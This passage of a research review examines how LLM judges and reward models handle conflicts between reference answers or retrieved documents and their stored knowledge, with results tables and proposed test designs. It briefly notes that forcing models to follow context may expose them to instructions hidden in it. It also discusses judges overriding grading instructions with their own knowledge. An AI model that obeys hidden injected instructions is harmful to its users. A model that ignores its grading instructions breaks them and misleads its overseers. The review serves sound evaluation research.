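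This could help with some outdated facts. If a little-known politician takes office after a judge's training data ends, the judge has few stored facts that count against the new name. India is different because a model has read a great deal about it.

The other analysis used FreshQA's labels, which class each fact as never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about facts that change often, and so defer to the reference more readily. If so, judges should handle updated references best for the facts that go out of date most often, such as the holder of a sports record. But every new reference in this comparison was false, so the result shows how readily judges accept wrong answers to fast-changing questions, and only suggests that they would accept right ones.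 Facts that stay true for decades and then change, such as which country has the most people, may be riskier.

The difference between datasets fits the same pattern. SciQ, whose facts are well established and rarely change, had the largest gaps for most judges, while PopQA generally had the smallest. Lee and colleagues point out that PopQA mostly asks "who" questions, for which one name is about as coherent an answer as another.

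### Prompting as a remedy

The simplest remedy would be a better prompt, and Lee and colleagues tried four prompting methods with GPT-4o. In the "direct" prompt, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade by the reference alone. Another prompt included worked examples, some with swapped references. In a chain-of-thought prompt, they asked for up to five points of written reasoning before the verdict, and the last method took a majority vote over several such responses. The table shows the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

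| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 9.2 |
| Chain of thought | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 17.8 | 2.1 |
| Chain of thought, majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

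The direct prompt was the only one that helped in every column. It removed about a third of the gap for random swaps but very little of the gap for plausible ones. Worked examples made plausible swaps slightly worse. Rewording the basic prompt with grading instructions from an older study raised GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ to 74.3 points.

Chain of thought had opposite effects on the two types of swap. It cut the gap for plausible swaps on FreshQA from 8.4 points to 2.1 but raised the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2. On PopQA, however, the gap for random swaps also fell. The researchers read 50 responses to random swaps that GPT-4o had graded correctly under the standard prompt and incorrectly with chain of thought. In all 50, GPT-4o's written reasoning overrode the reference with the model's own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle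 Book*, and the new reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked "Bing Russell" wrong. The researchers picked only cases in which the verdict had got worse, so the 50 responses show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

A developer worried about outdated facts might still choose chain of thought, since real changes look more like plausible swaps than random ones. The harm it did on random swaps also seems specific to prompting an older model to explain itself. GPT-5 and the larger reasoning Qwen model, which learned to reason during training, handled random swaps far better than GPT-4o did with any prompt.

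*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested another kind of prompt change. It gave 13 safety judges, which decide whether a request is harmful, a written safety policy and then altered it. One altered policy declared all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find support. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so the judges had probably been applying standards from their training all along.

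The researchers then removed every mention of safety. They kept the definitions but asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2. With these neutral labels, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. The judges had evidently understood the definitions, but the words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to have led them to apply the standards they had learned.

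Most of the judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, presumably because they had learned no competing rule about ball sports. Errors reappeared on requests that were harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misclassified between 15% and 45% of those.

A similar change might help judges of facts. Grading prompts usually ask whether an answer is "correct", which ordinarily means "true". A developer could ask instead whether the answer and the reference name the same thing, and use the labels 1 and 2. Lee and colleagues did not try this, and a result about safety rules may not carry over to facts. Developers train models to hold firm on safety, so they may have intended some of the resistance that Alloula and colleagues measured.

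The other experiment gave judges information that filled a gap in their knowledge without contradicting it. It used 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, with a short explanation of each new term. The explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06, or about 10%. Explanations of regional terms in the four-language set, most of which the judges probably knew already, gave no consistent benefit. Judges were also more likely to change a verdict when the request contained words that are rare in large collections of web text. As with obscure names and fast-changing facts, supplied text has the most influence on subjects the model knows least about.

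### Whether a judge should follow a wrong reference

One could object to counting all these verdicts as failures, because Joyce John II did not win the award and a judge that rejects that answer is arguably doing its job. Lee and colleagues reply that a judge in this kind of evaluation should follow its instructions and grade against the reference, even when the reference conflicts with its stored knowledge. They add that creating a controlled conflict requires artificial swaps.

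The reply is convincing for benchmarks because some test sets deliberately use counterfactual answers, and a judge that substitutes its own answers would make the scores meaningless. The standard prompt had no instruction for judges to disregard their own knowledge, so unclear instructions may explain some of the gap. But the direct prompt had that instruction, and GPT-4o still had a gap of 22.5 points on NQ-Open.

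In training, though, the developer usually uses the reference only as a means of getting true answers. For that purpose, GPT-4o's behaviour looks more sensible than its accuracy suggests. It rejected about 73% of the answers that matched a random reference, but accepted at least 83% of those that matched a real reference it disagreed with. A judge that relied only on its stored knowledge would have rejected both. GPT-4o may partly have been distinguishing believable references from absurd ones, which is useful when references contain errors. GPT-5 followed even the absurd references almost every time, so it would pass on errors in the references.

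A small experiment in *Task Matters* illustrates the objection. The researchers used GPT-4o to grade answers based on passages, some of which were false, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 among the annotators. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was just "Yes." The graded answer agreed but repeated the passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

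*Task Matters* treats this as a failure to follow instructions, which it was under the grading rules. But for training, the verdict seems like a better reward than the one the rules required. The example also isn't a clean knowledge conflict, since GPT-4o disputed other claims in the answer, not the reference. With 50 examples, about three verdicts may account for the difference between the two kappas.

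The paper suggests that newer models may make judge bias worse, but its evidence comes from GPT-5.2 answering questions rather than judging answers. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible and contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, it dropped from 89.2% accuracy to 33.7% if given a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge. The second result suggests the opposite problem, a judge that follows the supplied text too readily. The paper also warns that forcing models to follow their context could make them easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in it.

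Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges directly in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Each model marked the answers with no solution, with the official solution and with a false one. Another model made the false solutions by altering the right answer, for example by flipping its sign or multiplying it by ten. The table shows the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

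| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

In this table, unlike in Lee and colleagues' study, following a false reference counts as an error. Every judge marked less accurately with a false solution than with none, so each would have done better relying on its own knowledge of physics. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference, but the deference was only partial. On the 652 questions for which human markers gave full marks, judges with a false solution withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks on average. A judge that followed the false solution completely would have withheld nearly all of them. Gemini and Claude, which made the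 smallest errors, deferred least.

These judges gave marks without a written explanation, and their instructions told them to credit a clearly correct alternative method, which may have encouraged some independence. A model can also check a physics answer by redoing the calculation, which it can't do for most facts, such as who won an award. Even so, the results make it hard to say that newer judges have simply become obedient. When Lee and colleagues swapped the reference, GPT-5 correctly rejected at least 91% of the original answers, whereas GPT-5.2 and its rivals often gave marks to right answers that contradicted a false solution.

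Such conflicts are rare when references are accurate and the questions are ordinary. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error among 30 manually checked verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question about *The Cat in the Hat*. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model configurations graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations, using a rubric that included the official answer. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the official answer, scores rose, the judges became unreliable, and how much effort a judge put in began to matter. A correct reference can therefore largely make up for differences in what judges know, which is a strong reason to supply one.

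References can also go out of date, and a judge that follows an outdated reference will penalise the current answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They estimate that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's labels mark as incorrect are correct. Many of these errors come from incomplete reference lists, and some come from outdated references. For 26 such answers, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that saw facts retrieved from other sources gave between 0.65 and 0.78.

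Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise checks it against a note drawn from Wikipedia. On new answers, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm took an average of 0.082 off the score of correct answers, compared with 0.198 for a judge that gave a simple verdict from the references. FactForm also gave wrong answers a higher average score, 0.073 compared with 0.027.

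This design helps keep a current answer from being marked wrong because the reference is outdated. If the reference is "China" and the policy answers "India", the grader consults the note, which should support "India". The design is less effective at penalizing the outdated answer. "China" matches the reference, so it gets full marks before the grader consults the note, unless a separate check for false statements catches the error. Both answers could then score close to 1, leaving a reward margin of about zero despite the current evidence available to the grader.

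## Reward models scoring answers based on retrieved documents

Many questions have no reference answer, so developers give the reward model the documents that the policy retrieved. These are harder to use than a reference answer because they can be long, they can disagree with each other, and nothing in the prompt marks any of them as correct. Two benchmarks test reward models under these conditions, without training a policy. RAG-RewardBench is named for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from retrieved documents. Its test of conflicting documents treats the true answer as the better one, while ContextualJudgeBench favors the answer that the supplied text supports.

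### How RAG-RewardBench labels the better answer

Jin and colleagues took questions from 18 sources and retrieved documents for them with six search methods, including Google. They had 24 language models answer from these documents, ranging from open models with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Four commercial models then scored the answers on qualities such as correctness and faithfulness to the documents. The researchers dropped prompts on which the four disagreed, averaged the remaining scores, and formed 1,485 pairs of answers whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points. Pairs with wider gaps turned out to be easier for reward models. In a sample of 50 pairs from each of the benchmark's six parts, the labels had an average correlation of 0.84 with a human annotator's preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement.

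The four models that supplied the labels also have parametric memory. If a fact had changed after their training data ended, all four might have preferred the outdated answer, and the check for disagreement would not have detected the error. This labelling method is therefore poorly suited to questions about recent changes.

### False documents beside true ones

The conflict subset has 184 pairs, with questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. GPT-4o wrote the false documents. One question asks for the highest mountain in Great Britain. Four invented documents, in styles from an encyclopedia entry to a climber's social media post, say it is "Mount Glencoe". At least two genuine passages in the same prompt name Ben Nevis.

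True passages can therefore remain beside the false ones, so this is partly a conflict between documents. The researchers also describe the subset as involving conflicts among the retrieved documents. For an obscure PopQA question, though, the search may have found no true passage.

A reward model could get the Ben Nevis pair right because it learned the answer in training, gives more weight to the genuine passages, or prefers the more coherent response. In the preferred response, Claude 3.5 Sonnet points out that four of the references are wrong. In the rejected one, Llama-3.1-8B names Mount Glencoe and then mentions that a reference gives Ben Nevis as the tallest. The prompt instructs judges to pick the response that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The user's instruction is to answer from the references, but the prompt doesn't settle which source judges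 should trust.

The table shows how some of the 45 reward models did on this subset, where guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Kind | Preferred the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Judge | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 72.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 54.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Scalar | 51.1% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | Scalar | 41.3% |

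With only 184 pairs, the results for the two larger InternLM2 models are indistinguishable from chance. The smallest model preferred the misled answer in 108 pairs. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time, so the false documents may have influenced that model.

A reward model could get a high score here without reading the documents. Suppose it remembers the true answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

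k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

A reward model that ignored the documents and guessed whenever it didn't remember the answer would need to remember about 66% of the answers to score 83.2%, which is near the top of this test. That is plausible for a 70-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. If the facts had changed, the documents were current, and the model remembered outdated answers to the same 66% of questions, it would get all of those wrong and half of the others right. Its accuracy would be (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of questions whose answers it remembers. That is about 17%, far below chance.

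Running the benchmark again without the documents would show how much of each score comes from stored knowledge, but Jin and colleagues report no such run. The size trend among the InternLM2 models doesn't show this either, because larger models usually both store more facts and use documents better. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model will misjudge facts that have changed. If the smallest InternLM2 model did follow the false documents, it might also follow a true one that contradicts its stored knowledge.

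Jin and colleagues scored the two responses with nine models trained to answer from retrieved documents, comparing the probabilities each model gave to the responses. All nine gave the true answer the higher probability less than half the time (41.8% to 47.8%). One possible reason is that a language model gives high probability to text that repeats its prompt, and the misled response repeats the false documents.

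The benchmark does include some questions about facts that change, in the 39 FreshQA pairs of its helpfulness part, but Jin and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. The better response in those pairs may also differ from the worse one in many ways besides being current.

### Whether benchmark scores predict selected answers

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how much it helps in best-of-N sampling. They took 200 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining facts from several documents. Two Llama models wrote 32 answers per question, and seven reward models each picked the best one. The average correlation between benchmark accuracy and improvement was 0.80.

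This correlation of 0.80 is the only evidence in either benchmark about how scores affect which answers a developer ends up with. It does not extend to knowledge conflicts, because the accuracy figures came from the benchmark's multi-step reasoning pairs, not from its conflict subset. It is also based on only seven reward models, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97.

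### ContextualJudgeBench's order of criteria

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of responses based on a supplied text. They treat the text as correct and rank responses by four criteria in a fixed order:

1. If the text doesn't contain the answer, a refusal beats an answer. If it does, an answer beats a refusal.
2. If both responses are answers, the better one is more faithful, meaning that the text supports its claims.
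3. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one is better.
4. If both are equally complete, the more concise one is better.

The criteria do not include truth. The researchers produced some of the rejected responses by telling a language model to write an answer that could be correct but that the text did not support. A reward model that preferred such an answer because it was true would lose a point here, whereas preferring the true answer earns a point on RAG-RewardBench's conflict subset.

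The criteria also don't cover whether the text is current. In one pair, the question is who has the number one pick in the NBA draft "this year", and the text is about the 2015 draft. The preferred response names the Minnesota Timberwolves and gives the year as 2015, while the rejected one adds an unsupported claim about 2018. The preferred response still doesn't answer the question for anyone asking in a later year.

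The main measure is consistent accuracy. A judge compares each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and is counted as correct only if it picks the better response both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a judge that always picked the first response would score zero. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so the order doesn't matter, and random guessing would score 50%. Scores for judges and scalar models are therefore not directly comparable.

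OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did best, with a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. This average is a poor measure of whether o1 used the text, because it combines very different results. When the text contained the answer, o1 correctly preferred the answer to a refusal 96.0% of the time, and it picked the more faithful of two answers 84.4% of the time. It picked the more concise answer only 15.3% of the time, probably because judges tend to favour longer ones. On pairs where the text did not contain the answer and a refusal was the better response, o1 scored 48.4%, which is the result most relevant to memory.

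### Why reward models rejected justified refusals

Scalar reward models did much worse on those pairs. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model (version 0.2) preferred a justified refusal to an unsupported answer only 8.0% of the time. The next table shows how often four models preferred the refusal in their tests. The last column shows how often the same models picked the better response in RAG-RewardBench's own test of when to decline.

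| Scalar reward model | Preferred refusal when the text had the answer | Preferred refusal when it did not | Correct on RAG-RewardBench's pairs about declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 70.5% |
| Skywork 27B | 11.2% | 23.2% | 82.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 66.4% |
| InternLM2-20B | 15.6% | 31.2% | 71.4% |

A reward model that used the text would rarely prefer a refusal when the text contained the answer (first column) and would often prefer one when it didn't (second column). The Skywork 8B model's figures are almost equal, at 18 and 20 refusals out of 250. InternLM2-7B preferred refusals more often when the text contained the answer than when it didn't. The comparison is rough because the two groups of pairs use different questions and texts, but the text seems to have had little effect on these two models' choices.

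In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran a Skywork 8B reward model on a smaller portion of the benchmark. It chose the justified refusal in 2.0% of cases and the unjustified one in 30.0%. The exact figures evidently depend on the sample or the setup, but both studies found that the model almost never chose a justified refusal.

Knowledge learned in training could explain this. The researchers had a language model write the unsupported answers and didn't let it say that it didn't know. The model may have used facts it learned in training, so some of its answers may be true. A reward model that had learned the same facts would score those answers highly.

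The other explanation is that these reward models score answers above refusals, whether or not they have stored knowledge of the subject. Xu and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that the training data for judges rarely contains justified refusals, so judges learn to rate the response that attempts the task as better.

Their own experiments with judges support the second explanation. The standard prompt set out the whole order of criteria. In another version, they told the judge only to prioritise whether a refusal was valid. The new prompt reversed some judges' preferences:

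| Judge and prompt | Consistent accuracy when an answer was better | Consistent accuracy when a refusal was better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all criteria | 28.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Atla-Selene-8B, all criteria | 74.4% | 26.4% |
| Atla-Selene-8B, refusal only | 8.4% | 88.4% |

Rewording the prompt changed which kind of response these judges favored, and they favored it whether or not the text contained the answer. It did not change their stored knowledge or make them better at reading the text. Atla-Selene was built from Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference between the two under the standard prompt also looks like a change in preference. Coman and colleagues describe the Skywork reward model as falling to 8.0% from its base model's 43.2%, but these figures are not directly comparable because their chance levels differ (50% and 25%).

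Scalar reward models may be harder to correct in this way because, as Xu and colleagues point out, developers cannot explicitly instruct them to follow a particular order of criteria. Additional training can help. Coman and colleagues trained reward models on pairs that included documents, and these models preferred the justified refusal between 66% and 83% of the time.

The same four models usually picked the better response in RAG-RewardBench's refusal cases (last column of the first table in this section), which is some evidence against a general preference for answering. The difference from ContextualJudgeBench most likely comes from the quality of the wrong answers. One rejected response in RAG-RewardBench names Richard Rodgers as "very likely" the composer of a song called "I Bet", but includes the caveat that no reference confirms this. The rejected answers in ContextualJudgeBench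 came from a model instructed to be specific. Reward models may prefer a refusal to a visibly uncertain guess, but not to a confident answer.

Length is a less likely cause, because refusals in ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable pairs average 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and answers average 63, and the supplied texts average only 418. Checking for length effects is more important in other tests, such as Franzone and colleagues' legal data. Justified refusals there averaged about 12 tokens and unsupported answers about 104, so a reward model could do well or badly just by favouring shorter or longer responses.

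A direct control would separate memory from a preference for answering. It would compare the scores of a refusal and a confident answer while independently varying whether the reward model remembers the answer and whether the text contains it. Questions about invented people would cover the cases without memory. Memory could not explain a preference for a confident answer about an invented person whom the text never mentions, but it would be the better explanation if the preference appeared only with familiar facts. Adding the answer to the text should also lower the refusal's score relative to the answer's, and the size of that change would show how much the reward model used the text.

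### The closest test with real changes

No published study appears to have measured how scalar reward models score answers about real facts that have changed. Lee and colleagues, who tested judges by swapping the reference answer, knew of no earlier systematic work even on how judges handle knowledge conflicts when grading answers to questions.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, came closest, with four prompted judges and 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. A judge received a question about which document specified some protocol on a given date, an answer citing one document, and short descriptions of an older and a newer document. For each replacement, the researchers wrote four matched answers:

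- One cited the replaced standard, which was wrong.
- One cited its successor, which was right.
- One cited the replaced standard for a date before the replacement existed, which was also right.
- One cited a different old standard that a newer one had updated without replacing, which was right too.

The last two answers show whether a judge objects to anything old. Given only the descriptions, the judges identified 31 to 46 of the 48 replaced standards. They wrongly objected to 6 to 9 of the 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and they almost never objected to the answers with earlier dates.

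The researchers then deleted half of the entries in a record of replacements and added a line from that record. For the 24 deleted replacements, the record listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 replacements the judges caught.

| Judge | Descriptions only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
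| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

These judges relied too much on a supplied text rather than on memory. They still failed when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. With the warning, three judges regained most of their lost catches, but they also resumed making false objections to updated standards. GPT-5.5's false objections, for example, rose from none to 8 out of 48. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning made the judges go back to the descriptions, not that it helped them weigh the two sources.

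The experiment doesn't cover the case where a judge's memory is outdated and the document is current. Some judges may have learned about the replacements in training, in which case their memory was right and the record was wrong. The experiment also didn't test any scalar reward models, and a judge's list of objections contains no reward margin.

### Designing the missing test

Researchers could test reward models with material from two studies of question-answering models. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark about outdated information, pairs old and current answers with dated sources. Each item in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) has a current answer, an answer that used to be right, and a genuine document supporting each. The labels should come from the dated sources, since a panel of language models might share the outdated belief that the test is meant to detect.

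The first step is to find out what the reward model has stored. For each question, the researcher would write a current and an outdated answer that differ only in the fact itself, and have the model score both without a document. If the outdated answer scores clearly higher, the model's stored knowledge favours it. This test is safer than relying on the training cutoff, because a model's knowledge is often older than that.

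Scores also depend on wording. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example in which a scalar reward model scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" without a document and rated "Rome" highest, above longer correct answers. The researcher should therefore average over several phrasings, using one set to choose the questions and a separate set to measure the effect of documents. Otherwise, some questions would be chosen because their first measurement happened to be unusually low, and their margins would seem to improve on the second even if the document had no effect.

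The researcher next adds documents to the test. A current document should raise the margin, and an unrelated document of the same length should leave it about the same. Both conditions are necessary because a reward model whose scores never moved would look reliable if the researcher tested only the unrelated document. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that both are necessary for judges too. Judges that scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after an irrelevant edit scored only 0.319 for changing it after a relevant one.

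If a current document fails to raise the margin, the reward model may be relying on its stored fact, or it may be unable to use documents at all. Length alone can make a judge less accurate. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on pairs of responses to long texts. With less than 1,000 tokens of text, the best judge was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. Part of that failure came from verdicts in the wrong format, an error a scalar model can't make. But the FreshQA prompts in RAG-RewardBench average 3,100 tokens, so length could well affect the results of a test of changed facts.

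Invented facts can separate the two explanations. A document could name the largest city of a made-up country, and the reward model would score that name and another made-up one as answers. In the hypothetical results that follow, the margin for the invented fact is the score of the answer in the document minus the score of the other answer.

| Imaginary reward model | Changed fact, unrelated document | Changed fact, current document | Invented fact, unrelated document | Invented fact, relevant document |
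|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows documents | −2.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Follows documents only where it has no stored answer | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Cannot use documents | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two models both score the outdated answer higher despite the current document, but only the first of the two can use documents when it has no competing fact in memory. Better reading would help the second model, but it might do little for the first, which already reads well and still scores answers by what it learned in training.

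Two more conditions would test whether a reward model judges the documents it receives as well as follows them. The first uses a forged page that names Indonesia as the most populous country. A reward model that raised Indonesia's score as much as it raised India's would be following any text it received. The second, based on Shah and colleagues' dated questions, keeps the same documents and answers but asks which country had the most people in 2015. The margin should turn negative, since China is then the right answer. A reward model that had merely learned to favour the newest document would get this question wrong.

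With 200 changed facts, the share of positive margins would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The researcher could then use the same questions to test which responses the reward model selects. A policy that sometimes gives the current answer and sometimes the outdated one would write 32 responses to each question, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The researcher would count how often the highest-scoring response gave the current answer, first without the document and then with it.

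## Why a reward model's score can reflect its training more than its prompt

A reward model that scores "China" above "India", even though the prompt includes a current population table, may have inherited the outdated fact from the language model it was built on. It may also have learned from preference pairs to judge answers while making little use of the prompt. Researchers have found some evidence of both in experiments on values, maths solutions and image captions. None of these experiments tested a fact that had changed, so applying their results to outdated answers requires an inference.

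### What a reward model keeps from its base model

A reward model's accuracy depends partly on its base model, the language model it is trained from. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models on the same data. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best base model of similar size improved results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3% to 14%.

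Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked whether the base model also affects which answers a reward model favours. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the model's vocabulary as a reply, so they were certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. They describe two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

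To see whether the pattern was general, they tested ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how the models ranked words that psychologists link to agency, or individual goals ("success", "skills"), and to communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

For the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The ten top-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. For the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A general bias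 toward the word "love" would have raised its rank for both questions, so the reward models must have used the question to some extent.

The base models already differed in the same way. The researchers compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 of the nouns. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

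They also compared the two families with the implicit-reward formula behind DPO. Any two language models, π₁ and π₂, define a reward that would turn the first into the second:

r₁→₂(x,y) = c(x) + β log [π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)]

Here c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, like the term with Z(x) in the DPO formula. The ratio gives misleading results for tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9, whereas a real difference between 90% and 10% gives only 2.2. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for its probability under Gemma and q for its probability under Llama, the score is

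½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap usually grew with model size.

To find out how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same settings and preference pairs. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and mitigating it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. Even that many did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and the others. Another group's reward models still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group's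 training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and may preserve its biases too.

The bias may also have persisted partly because Christian and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the bias.

### Whether facts carry over in the same way

These results are about values, mostly in one-word answers, so extending them to facts is an inference. No prompt contained a document, so they apply only to the reward margin without evidence.

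A reward model inherits both facts and values from its base model, and preference training may correct a single fact more slowly than a general value. This is because many pairs in a large dataset touch on relationships or achievement, but perhaps none covers which country has the most people. But people probably agree about facts more often than about values, so a few pairs on the right subject could have a clear effect. A question like "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, so the data does not necessarily lead different reward models to favour the same one.

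One way to test whether a reward model inherits outdated facts would be to take two versions of the same base model, one trained on data from before India overtook China as the most populous country and one on data from after, and train both on the same preference pairs. If the older version still gave the correct answer a lower reward margin over the outdated one, the reward model would have inherited the outdated fact from its base model. Comparing Llama with Gemma would be a worse test, because both families may have learned that China is the most populous country.

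There is also some evidence that familiarity alone can raise a score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), several of the same researchers found that reward models tend to score common English words higher than rare ones. This was true of all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, of eight when it asked for the "greatest", and of seven when it asked for the "worst". The researchers controlled for whether the words were positive or negative, and suggest that the base model's word probabilities may be leaking into the reward.

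A similar effect could favour outdated answers, which have often appeared in more text than their replacements. But the study measured how common words are in English, not how often they appear as the answer to a particular question, and "China" and "India" are both common.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect for longer texts. On 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for differences in the reward models' training data.

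### Scoring solutions without the question

Inheritance could explain why a reward model favours "China", but not why a table in the prompt would fail to change that preference. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much maths reward models depend on the prompt by removing parts of their input. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct. An outcome model scores the solution as a whole, while a process model scores each step.

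Language models wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward models scored them with the full input and with parts of it missing or changed. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing steps of the solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of maths problems, when the reward model chose the best of 16 solutions (Skywork) or 8 (Llama).

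| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Second half of solution removed | Question from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 29.7 | 23.2 |

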